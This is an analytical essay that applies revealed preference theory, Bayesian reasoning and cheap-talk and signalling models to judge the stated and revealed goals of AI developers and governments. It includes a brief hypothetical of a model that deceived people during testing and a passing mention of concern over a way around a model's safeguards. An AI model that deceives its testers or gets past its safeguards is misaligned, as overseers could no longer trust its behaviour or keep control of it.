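# Stated and revealed success criteria of AI developers and governments

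## The stated goals of AI developers and governments

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said in its tax filings for 2022 and 2023 that its mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", as quoted by Bizz Buzz. In October 2025 it turned its commercial arm into a corporation whose investors hold ordinary shares and gain in proportion to any rise in its value, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

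Those two facts fit more than one account of what OpenAI wants. OpenAI says the new structure lets it raise the money and hire the people its mission needs. A sceptic would say the company now gives profit more weight than it did. Three terms help in deciding between such accounts. A *success criterion* is the standard an actor would use to judge whether the development of advanced AI had gone well. The *stated criterion* is the one an actor announces in charters, strategies, speeches or filings. The *revealed criterion* is the one that best explains the actor's choices, given its options and beliefs.

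What a choice shows about an actor's goals depends on what the actor believed and what options it had. If a company releases a dangerous model that it honestly believes is harmless, the release is little evidence of how much the company cares about harm. A government that buys foreign chips because its own industry makes none has not shown a preference for foreign chips.

This section covers governments and *frontier developers*, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Many of them describe their goals in terms of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, or superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability.

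### Current wording

The companies' statements come from documents of unequal legal weight. Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, restated the company's mission in *Our principles* and listed five principles for pursuing it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described its purpose to investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, states its mission in one sentence on an undated web page, *Finding humour in AI*.

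Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a long essay on superintelligence on August 10, 2026 (Osmonbekov, 2026). The central passage appears in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. Elon Musk's AI company xAI has belonged to his rocket company, SpaceX, since February 2026 and is now called SpaceXAI, Quartz reports. Its goals therefore appear in SpaceX's share prospectus, the *S-1/A*. The mission wording was already in the original filing of May 20, 2026, which Lichtenberg (2026) covered that day in *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market*.

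The clearest short statement of the United States' goals is President Trump's Executive Order 14179 of January 2025, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The United Kingdom's goals are in the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote and the government endorsed that same month. The European Union stated its aims in Article 1 of the AI Act, its main AI law, in June 2024. China's government issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025.

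| Actor | Wording of the goal | Source and date | Kinds of goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | "ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity" | Altman, April 2026 | Broad benefit, safety, growth |
| Anthropic | "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" | Anthropic, October 2026 | Safety, broad benefit |
| Google DeepMind | "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" | Google DeepMind, undated | Broad benefit, safety |
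| Meta | "building personal superintelligence for everyone" | Fox Business, quoting the essay of August 2026 | Broad benefit, leadership |
| xAI (SpaceX) | "to understand the true nature of the universe" | SpaceX, 2026 | Broad benefit, growth |
| United States | "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" | Executive Order 14179, January 2025 | Leadership, growth, broad benefit |
| United Kingdom | to be an "AI maker" | AI Opportunities Action Plan, January 2025 | Growth, leadership |
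| European Union | "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence" | AI Act, June 2024 | Safety, growth |
| China | AI as an "international public good" | Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Broad benefit, safety, growth |

### Four kinds of goal

The last column sorts the goals into four kinds, based on each quotation and the passages around it. Safety means avoiding AI harms, from local damage to catastrophe. Broad benefit means the gains reach most people. Leadership means staying ahead of rival companies or countries. Growth covers revenue, investment, infrastructure and national income.

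Mission statements alone are a poor guide to stated goals. OpenAI's current one doesn't mention safety, but Altman goes on to accept a responsibility to prevent catastrophic harm and to err on the side of caution when the evidence is uncertain. China's 2025 plan presents AI as a shared good, while its 2017 national AI plan, which runs to 2030, aimed to make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation. SpaceX's stated aim of understanding the universe is about knowledge and fits none of the four kinds of goal well. Elsewhere in its prospectus, though, the company says it wants AI to become "a force for human flourishing" and plans to "prioritize growth and investment" in its AI business.

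AI developers can also use the word "safety" while fearing different things. Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Zuckerberg named the concentration of power as the biggest risk of AI (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*), and Altman's first principle is likewise to resist concentration. Someone who mainly fears concentrated power can describe giving everyone a strong model as a safety measure, while someone who mainly fears catastrophic misuse may see the same release as the danger.

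Another difficulty is that several actors present one kind of goal as a means to another. Anthropic writes in *Claude's Constitution Overview* that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than developers less focused on safety, and calls this a "calculated bet". By this argument, a strong competitive position serves safety. Zuckerberg similarly argues that because most other laboratories build AI for institutions, individuals will hold more power if Meta's principles lead. Altman attributes OpenAI's very large purchases of computing power to a belief in universal prosperity. Trump's order presents dominance as a means to human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security.

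These arguments may be sincere, and some may be right, but they make the stated criterion hard to test. A developer that wants growth for its own sake and one that wants growth to make AI safe will both raise money, buy chips and try to keep up with rivals. Their conduct should differ only when growth no longer helps make AI safe.

### What the texts leave unranked

Most of these documents list several goals but give no rule for choosing among them. Altman acknowledges this more openly than most, writing that there may be periods when OpenAI has to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". Empowerment means giving users wide freedom, and resilience means preparing society for new risks. Altman does not rank the two or describe what would trigger the trade. Article 1 of the EU AI Act combines the uptake of AI with a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights,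 also without ranking them.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a legal form for companies that commit to a public purpose alongside profit. The law requires Anthropic's directors to balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public purpose in its charter, but it lets the directors decide how much weight to give each. This duty is legally binding, unlike the "Don't Be Evil" motto that Google printed in its 2004 prospectus, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). But experts told ABC News that Anthropic keeps wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

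Anthropic and OpenAI are partial exceptions. On its company page, *Making AI systems you can rely on*, Anthropic calls its mission "the final arbiter in our decisions". OpenAI accepted a narrower and firmer rule when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed it to restructure. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission in safety and security decisions. Such a rule puts the mission above shareholders' returns, but it does not settle what to do when the mission gives reasons both for and against a decision, as it would if an early release brought medical advances to many people and also raised the chance of a serious accident.

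Suppose a developer has finished a model and its testers want two more months to examine a worrying result, while a rival is about to launch. Releasing now would serve growth and leadership, and arguably broad benefit, since people would get a useful tool sooner. Waiting would serve safety. A mission statement that contains all four goals is consistent with either choice, so readers couldn't use it to predict the decision. The decision shows which goal the developer put first, given the trade-offs and evidence it faced. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, made a similar point about Anthropic, telling ABC News that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Kreps asked whether Anthropic and OpenAI would loosen their models' guardrails under competition from Chinese models with fewer restrictions.

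### Who decides

"OpenAI wants" and "the United States wants" are shorthand for the output of groups whose members may disagree, and in a company, different parties can own the shares and choose the directors. After OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, held 26% of the company, but it appoints every member of the company's board and can replace them at any time. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation's power over the board is a weaker check in practice than it appears. Under the arrangement announced then, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety and security committee, also sits on the company's board, so the directors would mostly be deciding whether to remove themselves.

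Anthropic divides control between a trust and its founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. Under the October 2026 filing, a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other stockholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left.

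Musk held 85.1% of the combined votes at SpaceX before the share sale, according to the Chinese business outlet 虎嗅网, in *SpaceX公布招股书，目标估值高达2万亿美元* (2026). SpaceX told investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that he would be able to control the outcome of shareholder votes afterwards. xAI began as a public benefit corporation but had given up that status by May 2024, Quartz reports. Zuckerberg also holds a majority of the votes at Meta. Google DeepMind has its own chief executive, Demis Hassabis, but it is a unit of Google and depends on Google for money and computing power.

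A company's legal form affects how much its decisions reveal about its directors' priorities. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told ABC News that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, their duties to shareholders would have obliged them to accept an offer so far above the company's worth. If he is right, the sale is weak evidence of what the directors wanted. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more room to refuse an offer, so their choices are better evidence of their priorities.

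Suppliers of computing power can influence AI developers without having votes. 虎嗅网 reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX, the owner of a direct rival, $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, and the SpaceX contract at its full monthly rate would take more than a fifth of that. A developer with obligations of this size has to keep revenue coming in, whoever sits on its board, and a long delay to a profitable model costs it more than it would have cost a small research laboratory.

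Governments also divide decisions among several bodies. A US president sets policy by executive order and directs the agencies, but Congress writes the statutes and controls spending. British cabinets usually command a majority in Parliament, so their plans are more likely to become law. In the EU, the Commission proposes laws, the Parliament and the member governments amend and adopt them, and the Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models. China's Communist Party leadership and State Council set national plans that ministries and provinces carry out. A presidential speech is therefore weak evidence of what Congress will fund, and a Commission strategy is weak evidence of what member states will pay for.

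### Why the difference matters

Outsiders have to plan around how they expect developers and governments to act under pressure. Regulators who doubt that a developer will keep its safeguards when a rival drops them will want binding rules rather than voluntary promises. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were cautious in this way with OpenAI. Although its mission already committed it to benefiting all of humanity, they secured 20 written concessions before letting its restructuring go ahead, according to Not For Private Gain.

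Employees make a similar judgment when they join a company for its mission, often taking part of their pay in shares. Investors face the opposite risk, because a company that means what it writes about public benefit may one day turn down profitable business. ABC News notes that shareholders generally dislike the public benefit form because it gives the board more power at their expense.

Rival companies may read a developer's stated goals more closely than anyone else. Anthropic says it hopes to start a "race to the top" in which developers compete to build the safest systems. That plan depends partly on customers rewarding safer products and partly on what other developers believe Anthropic will do. A company that expects Anthropic to hold back a risky model can take longer to test its own. If it expects Anthropic to release the model anyway, it may see each extra month of testing as lost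 ground and cut its tests short, even though both companies would have preferred to wait.

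## Inferring goals from choices

Economists have a formal method, called *revealed preference*, for inferring what someone wants from what they choose. If a developer buys A when it could have afforded B, then A is "revealed preferred" to B. The purchase doesn't show which one the developer preferred if B was too expensive for it to buy.

Paul Samuelson introduced the method in 1938. Economists at the time explained purchases by utility, the satisfaction a buyer gets from goods, which nobody knew how to measure. Samuelson proposed "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) and defining preferences by choices alone. Most economists still treated preferences as something in the buyer's mind and used his method to infer them.

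### The axioms

Economists now call Samuelson's restriction on choices the weak axiom of revealed preference. Someone who buys A when B is affordable must not, on another occasion, buy B when A is affordable. To put this in symbols, let xₜ be the bundle of goods that a buyer chooses on occasion t, and pₜ the prices on that occasion. The cost of the bundle, written pₜ·xₜ, is each quantity times its price, added up. For any two different bundles xₜ and xₛ, the weak axiom requires:

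if pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·xₛ, then pₛ·xₜ > pₛ·xₛ.

So if the buyer could have afforded xₛ when it bought xₜ, then xₜ must have been too expensive when it bought xₛ.

The weak axiom compares two choices at a time and can miss a contradiction spread over three. Suppose a buyer takes A when it could have had B, B when it could have had C, and C when it could have had A. Each pair of choices may pass the weak axiom, but no ranking puts A above B, B above C and C above A. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such cycles of any length. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) defines GARP with two relations. xₜ R xₛ means that xₛ cost no more than xₜ on occasion t, when the buyer chose xₜ, and xₜ P xₛ means that xₛ cost strictly less. GARP forbids any chain x₁ R x₂ R … R xₖ in which xₖ P x₁.

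A buyer with a steady goal obeys GARP. Let U(x) be the value the buyer puts on bundle x. Each R link means U is at least as high for the first bundle as for the second, and a P link means it is strictly higher. A forbidden chain would therefore make U(x₁) greater than itself.

In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved the converse, which is much less obvious. If a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP, some continuous and increasing utility function explains every purchase in it. The function can be built step by step. For each occasion t, find a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ such that, for every pair of occasions,

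uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

Here uₜ is the value of the bundle the buyer chose, and λₜ is roughly the value of one more unit of money on that occasion. When GARP holds, such numbers exist and a computer can find them easily. The value of any bundle x is then the smallest value of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) over all occasions t.

The test needs one assumption, that the buyer always wants more of something. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that any record would pass without it, because a buyer who is indifferent among all bundles might buy anything.

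### A lab with 100 units to spend

Suppose an AI lab divides a budget of 100 between safety research and capability research. Safety comes first in each pair of numbers below, so prices of (2, 1) mean that a unit of safety research costs twice as much as a unit of capability research.

| Lab | Prices | Bundle bought | Cost | Cost of its other bundle at these prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
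| First lab, safety expensive | (2, 1) | (40, 20) | 100 | 80 |
| First lab, safety cheap | (1, 2) | (20, 40) | 100 | 80 |
| Second lab, safety expensive | (2, 1) | (20, 60) | 100 | 140 |
| Second lab, safety cheap | (1, 2) | (60, 20) | 100 | 140 |

No fixed preference over these two goods explains both of the first lab's purchases. When safety was expensive, the lab chose (40, 20), although it could have bought (20, 40) for 80 units and had 20 left over. When safety was cheap, it chose (20, 40), although it could have bought (40, 20) for 80. Each bundle is therefore strictly revealed preferred to the other.

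The contradiction does not show what caused it. Between the two purchases, the lab's priorities may have changed, a new director may have taken over, or an alarming test result may have changed the lab's view of the risks. The lab may also have cared about a third thing the table leaves out, such as its reputation with regulators. Amartya Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) notes that once time has passed between two choices, it is hard to tell inconsistency from a change of taste.

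Economists can measure the size of a contradiction with the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which *Revealed Rationality* (2026) sets out alongside Afriat's theorem. They shrink every budget by the same factor before comparing choices, and the index is the largest factor at which the contradictions disappear. A record that satisfies GARP scores 1. The first lab scores 0.8 because its two choices stop conflicting once its budget in the comparison is cut from 100 units to 80. A score just under 1 would be compatible with a steady goal and a few small mistakes, but wasting a fifth of the budget is harder to explain as carelessness.

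The second lab's choices are consistent, because when safety was expensive it could not afford (60, 20), which would have cost 140. If safety goes from cheap to expensive, this lab cuts its safety research from 60 units to 20 and its safety budget by a third, from 60 units of money to 40, yet its values need not have changed. One utility function that explains both purchases is the smaller of 2s + c and s + 2c, where s is safety and c is capability. This function treats the two goods alike.

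Other functions also explain the two purchases. One is the smaller of 2s + c and s + 2c + 30. Under this function, no affordable bundle beats the ones the lab bought, but the safety-heavy bundle (60, 20) ranks above (20, 60), by 130 to 100. Adding the 30 to the other term instead reverses the ranking. *Revealed Rationality* notes that many utility functions can fit the same finite data. Two labs with these different functions could both have made the original two purchases. But if each had 80 units to spend and both goods cost one unit, the lab that leans towards safety would buy (55, 25) and the other would buy (25, 55).

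In a real company, the "price" of safety includes salaries, computing time that could have gone into training a stronger model, and revenue lost while a finished product waits for its tests. The cost of waiting may rise when a rival is about to launch. Outsiders usually see the spending but have to guess at the price, so when a safety budget falls, they should consider whether the price has changed before drawing conclusions about the company's values.

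### Commitments and beliefs

Sen's main objection was that economists read too much into consistent choices. Sen wrote that egoists, altruists and class-conscious militants will all seem to be maximising their own utility as long as their choices are consistent, because the theory defines utility from those choices. Sen argued that this approach ignores sources of information other than choice and overlooks that a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which the chooser's own welfare is only one.

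Sen also separated sympathy from commitment, using an example quoted in *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012), a blog post on the essay. If knowing about the torture of others makes you sick, that is sympathy. If it leaves you feeling no worse off but you think it is wrong and are ready to help stop it, that is commitment. Acting from commitment can mean choosing what is worse for you. Sen concluded that researchers can't learn how much commitment matters by observing choices alone, and that they also need introspection and discussion.

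Suppose a developer has promised its safety testers a veto, and they use it to block a model. The developer may hold the model back because it agrees that the model is too risky, or because it promised to, even though it thinks the testers are wrong. Both motives lead to the same decision now but may lead to different decisions later. If new evidence convinced the developer's managers that the model was safe, a developer that had only agreed with the testers would want to release it at once, while one keeping its promise would wait for the testers to lift the veto.

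One reply is to widen the meaning of "preference". *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) explains that the philosopher Daniel Hausman defines a preference as a ranking that takes every relevant consideration into account. Under this definition, commitments are part of the preference, so choices can reveal it. But "the company preferred to hold the model back" then covers both motives and no longer helps to predict what happens when the evidence changes. It is more useful to treat the promise as a separate possible explanation and look for evidence of it, for example in board minutes or in what the company did when earlier promises became inconvenient.

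Hausman accepts the concept of preferences but rejects the idea that choices alone reveal them. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), he called the notion of revealed preference unclear and wanted economists to abandon it. Choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Beck gives the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado cream. An observer who saw only the act would expect Sam to go back for more. The observer also couldn't infer Sam's belief from the act without already knowing what Sam likes.

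Managers who release a model that deceived people in testing may not mind the deception, or they may think the test was bad.

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies that defenders of the theory need concede only that the analyst has to describe the options as the chooser saw them. Sam chose a spoonful of what seemed to be avocado, and that choice does reveal a preference. As Beck sets out the proposal, the description of an option must fit what the chooser believed about it and include any feature whose perceived presence or absence would have changed the choice.

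Critics answer that this brings back the psychology Samuelson wanted to remove. That is a serious problem for Samuelson's programme, but it matters little to people judging AI developers, who have no reason to look only at choices. Test reports, internal emails and risk assessments can show what a company believed when it acted, though they can also mislead, particularly if the company expected outsiders to read them.

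Choices also depend on beliefs and circumstances, which limits how well a record predicts later conduct. Beck uses Thoma's example of a person who drinks coffee on ordinary mornings but tea before an important meeting, to stay calm. Anyone who watched only on ordinary mornings would infer a fixed preference for coffee and predict the wrong drink on the day of the meeting. Similarly, a developer's record from years when no rival was close may be entirely consistent and still be a poor guide to how it would act in a tight race.

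### Groups as choosers

The axioms assume a single chooser. Companies and states are made up of many people, and a group can choose A over B, B over C and C over A even when each member's choices are consistent. Suppose three directors must decide whether to delay a model, release it to a few customers or release it to everyone.

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
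| A | Delay | Limited release | Full release |
| B | Limited release | Full release | Delay |
| C | Full release | Delay | Limited release |

In pairwise votes, the board prefers delay to limited release, limited release to full release, and full release to delay, each by two to one. If it votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the order of the votes determines the result. The board ends up with full release if it first votes on delay against limited release, but with delay if it first votes on limited release against full release. An observer therefore couldn't infer the board's attitude to risk from the outcome, because the outcome depends on the order chosen by whoever wrote the agenda.

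Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the problem extends well beyond majority voting. With three or more options, only dictatorship can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a coherent group ranking while meeting two modest conditions. The method must respect unanimous preferences, and the group's ranking of any two options must depend only on how members rank those two. Sen (1999), in his Nobel lecture, credited Arrow with the modern form of social choice theory, the field that studies such methods.

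The political scientist Graham Allison raised a related difficulty about governments in *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis. Allison compared three models, which treat a government as one rational actor, as a set of organisations following their routines, and as officials bargaining with one another. Soviet crews in Cuba built missile sites in their standard layout and did little to camouflage them, which helped American analysts identify them from the air. An analyst using the first model might suspect that Moscow wanted the Americans to find the missiles, while one using the second could explain the same evidence by the crews building the sites the way they always had.

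An AI ministry's purchases can follow from an old procurement rule, and an export control can be a compromise that none of the officials involved wanted. It would be a mistake to treat either result as the government's goal.

Groups may still have preferences. Francesco Guala argues that preferences are dispositions to choose, which depend on beliefs and can have many underlying causes. On that view, a committee can have a preference if it reliably chooses in a certain way, whatever goes on inside it. Whether a particular company does so is a factual question. If its choices stay the same after a change of chief executive, that supports describing it as a single actor. That description is also safer for SpaceX, where Musk controls the votes, than for the United States, where the president and Congress can pursue conflicting goals.

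### From yes or no to odds

Even when we know a single decision-maker's beliefs and the prices it faces, its choice can fit several goals. Suppose one lab seeks safety through leadership, along the lines of Anthropic's "calculated bet", and another seeks leadership alone. Both need powerful models, so both buy chips. The purchase is consistent with a desire to lead in both cases, so that consistency can't distinguish the two labs' goals.

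The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of an act under one goal divided by its probability under another. If two labs with different goals would each buy the chips with probability 0.95, the ratio is 1, and the purchase doesn't help an observer tell which lab made it.

Now suppose the lab has a comfortable lead and spends some of it on extra months of testing. Say that a lab seeking safety would do this with probability 0.6, since it might sometimes judge its existing tests sufficient, and that a lab seeking leadership alone would do it with probability 0.3, since a botched launch could cost it the lead. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic works for any others:

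odds after the act = odds before the act × (probability under the first goal ÷ probability under the second).

Suppose a lab that seeks safety has a 60% chance of doing extra testing, and a lab that doesn't has a 30% chance. If an observer starts at 50:50 and the lab does the testing, the odds that it seeks safety are multiplied by 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2. They become 2 to 1, and the observer's estimate rises to 67%. If the lab skips the testing, the odds are multiplied by 0.4 ÷ 0.7 instead, and the estimate falls to 36%. Anyone who would raise their estimate because a company acted has to lower it, at least a little, if the company had the chance to act and didn't.

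People who start from different estimates will still disagree after seeing the same evidence. The extra testing raises a sceptic's estimate from 10% to 18% and an admirer's from 90% to 95%. Both estimates should move in the same direction, though, and the sceptic's would pass 50% after four independent acts that each provide evidence this strong.

The result also depends on which goals the observer considers. The lab might instead mainly want to look respectable before selling shares, a goal that would lead it to do the extra testing with probability 0.9. If all three goals start out equally likely, the testing leaves the estimate for safety at 33%, lowers leadership to 17% and raises respectability to 50%. The testing had looked like good evidence of a concern for safety because leadership was the only alternative the observer had considered.

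Another error is to treat correlated acts as independent evidence. Suppose the lab does the extra testing, publishes an article about it and briefs the government on it. An observer who counts these as three independent acts, each with a ratio of 2, gets odds of 8 to 1, or 89%. But a lab that has decided to test for longer will probably publicise it whatever its goal. The observer should therefore judge how probable the article was under each goal, given that the lab had already done the testing. If that probability is 0.95 under both goals, the article adds no evidence, and if the same is true of the briefing, the estimate stays at 67%. If the article was somewhat more probable for a lab seeking safety, say 0.9 against 0.75, its ratio is 1.2, and the testing and the article together give 71%.

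The mistake grows quickly as the list gets longer. If ten announcements all follow from one decision, counting each at 2 to 1 would produce odds of 1,024 to 1 from evidence worth only 2 to 1. A chip order, a power contract and a data centre lease may all belong to a single plan to expand. Counting each company's safety pledge separately would be a similar mistake when several companies sign on the same day at the same government's request.

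Nobody can measure these probabilities precisely. Writing them down is still useful because it makes the observer state what the actor would have done under the rival goal, and it shows when a conclusion depends on a doubtful number. For example, if the probabilities for the extra testing were 0.5 and 0.4, the estimate would rise only from 50% to 56%.

### Questions to ask of any act

1. What else could the actor have done? Count only options that it had at the time and could afford. The second lab in the example never refused the safety-heavy bundle when safety was expensive, because it couldn't have bought it.

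2. What did the act cost, and who paid? Include delay, lost sales and computing time as well as money. An act that costs the actor almost nothing is usually probable under every goal, which puts its likelihood ratio close to 1.

3. What did the actor believe? Records from before the decision are better evidence than explanations from afterwards, when everyone knows how things turned out. If the records are missing, work out what the act would show under each plausible belief.

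4. Who decided? Find out who held the votes, who set the agenda and whether the organisation was simply following a routine. If different people made two decisions, a contradiction between them may not reflect anyone's change of mind.

5. Which rival goal predicts otherwise? Name at least one, estimate how probable the act would have been under it, and check whether the act follows from something already counted. If no plausible rival goal would have made the act less likely, it is not evidence for the favoured one.

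## Cheap talk, costly signals and messages for different audiences

A developer that cares about safety will say so, but so will one that cares only about growth, so the announcement alone reveals little about which kind of developer made it. Economists call a message *cheap talk* if it costs nothing to send, binds no one, and can't be checked at the time. But Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that a listener can often learn something from cheap talk, and they worked out how much.

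### How much cheap talk can convey

Their model has a sender who knows something and a receiver who has to act without knowing it. Suppose a developer has tested a new AI model and knows its safety, θ, on a scale from 0 (very dangerous) to 1 (harmless). A regulator knows only that every value of θ is equally likely. The developer sends a message, and the regulator then chooses how much freedom, a, to give the developer, also from 0 to 1.

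The regulator wants the freedom a to match the safety θ, so its loss is (a − θ)². The developer wants slightly more freedom, θ + b, so its loss is (a − θ − b)². Both sides know the size of the bias b.

Exact reports can't be credible. If the regulator believed every number, a developer whose model had a safety of 0.5 would report 0.5 + b. The regulator would learn to discount the reports, and the developer would inflate them further. A few messages can still be credible if each covers a range of values. The borders between the ranges are t₁, t₂ and so on, with t₀ = 0 and the last border at 1.

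1. A regulator that hears only which range θ is in does best by choosing the midpoint of that range.

2. A developer whose model lies exactly on a border must be indifferent between the messages on either side. Otherwise developers near the border would switch to the other message. The border developer's ideal, tᵢ + b, is therefore halfway between the two midpoints: tᵢ + b = ½[(tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2 + (tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/2].

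3. Rearranging gives tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b, so each range is longer than the one below it by 4b.

4. The N ranges must fill the scale, which means Nt₁ + 2N(N − 1)b = 1. Since t₁ has to be positive, N distinct messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1.

If b = 1/20, three messages pass the test, because 2 × 3 × 2 × 1/20 = 0.6, while four give 1.2 and fail. The first range has length (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.13, and the second is 0.2 longer, so the cut-offs are near 0.13 and 0.47. The developer can in effect tell the regulator that its model is "dangerous", "middling" or "safe". These three messages reduce the regulator's average squared error by 81% compared with no message.

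With b = 1/4, the developer can't credibly send even two different messages, because 2 × 2 × 1 × 1/4 equals 1 and the product must be below 1. The developer would call every model safe, so the regulator would learn nothing from the claim.

Cheap talk is therefore vague when interests differ, but it can still be informative. It is more precise when it goes against the speaker's interest. In the example with three messages, "dangerous" covers 13% of the scale and "safe" covers 53%, so a developer's admission narrows the range of possibilities far more than its reassurance does. Informative talk isn't guaranteed, because the model always has another equilibrium in which the regulator ignores the developer and the developer has no reason to say anything useful.

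### Paying to be believed

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how a sender can do better by paying for a signal. Suppose employers would pay 2 to an able worker and 1 to a less able one, but can't tell them apart. Each unit of education costs the able worker 0.5 and the less able worker 1, and teaches neither anything useful. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to anyone with less. The able worker studies, because 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 is more than 1. The less able worker doesn't, because 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 is less than 1. Employers can therefore tell the two apart, as they could with any threshold between 1 and 2.

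The signal works because it costs one type of developer more than the other. If every developer could afford it equally well, it would reveal nothing about their goals. Extra months of testing may meet Spence's condition, because both types gain a better reputation from the delay, but only a developer that values safety also benefits from having a safer model.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal that can make a government's threats believable. A government *sinks costs* when it spends resources upfront, whatever happens later, for example by mobilising troops. It *ties its hands* when it will suffer only if it backs down, for example when a leader makes a public threat and voters would punish the leader for dropping it. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but this also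 raises the risk of war, because a leader who has made it harder to back down may end up having to fight.

Fearon's distinction helps in classifying what an AI company puts at stake when it makes a statement.

| What makes the statement costly | Kind of cost | Example | Weak point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal liability | Tied hands | A claim in a share prospectus, or one about catastrophic risk under California's SB 53 | Covers facts better than aims or forecasts |
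| Money spent | Sunk | Salaries and computing time for safety research | The research may also improve the product |
| Forgone revenue | Sunk | Holding back a finished model | Outsiders can't see what it would have earned |
| Loss of staff | Tied hands | Researchers who joined because of a promise leave if the company breaks it | Cheap if the company can replace them easily |
| A rule the company cannot repeal alone | Tied hands | OpenAI's concessions to two attorneys general | The rule may leave wide discretion |

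Anthropic has made at least one statement that proved costly. It refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Nolan reports, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War then designated the company a national security risk. The refusal is better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than its mission statement is. It would be weaker evidence if the company had not expected such a strong reaction, or had expected the refusal to attract customers and recruits. It is also more relevant to Anthropic's priorities on surveillance and weapons than on human extinction.

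### Two listeners at once

In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989), Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons studied a sender who can talk to two receivers, either separately in private or together in public. A second listener can make a message more credible or make it uninformative.

Suppose a developer knows whether its new model is powerful or weak. It wants investors to think the model is powerful and a regulator to think it is weak. The table gives invented numbers for what the developer gains by telling the truth instead of lying.

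| The truth | Told to investors alone | Told to the regulator alone | Told to both in public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model is powerful | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| The model is weak | −2 | +3 | +1 |

In private, the developer would tell investors that the model is powerful and tell the regulator that it is weak, whatever the truth, so neither should believe the developer. When both audiences hear the same public statement, a lie that gains 2 with one loses 3 with the other, so the developer does best by being honest and both can believe what it says. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

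They call the opposite case subversion. Suppose the question is now whether the model is risky, and the developer gains 1 by telling its own safety staff the truth, because they will then work on the right problems. The developer wants investors to believe the model is safe, so it loses 2 if it admits to them that the model is risky. It would be honest in a private memo to the staff but not in a public statement, because admitting the risk to everyone would leave it 1 worse off. Neither the investors nor the staff could therefore learn anything from a public statement.

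Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, is sympathetic to cynics who have long seen Anthropic's warnings about its models as scare-mongering to market them. To a customer, a model too dangerous to release sounds very capable. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, the cynics think the company's bias runs the other way, which would make "dangerous" the self-serving message.

But governments hear the warnings too. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic had to disable both for every customer. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around the models' safeguards, so the company's own warnings may not have caused the order. The order still shows the kind of restrictions a company can face when its models have a reputation for being dangerous. If Anthropic expected such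 restrictions, it had a reason not to exaggerate the danger.

### Comparing audiences

A person who makes two statements within a few weeks usually has much the same information both times. If the statements differ, the listeners or the rules of the format are therefore probably the reason. This suggests comparing what the same speaker tells different audiences at about the same time.

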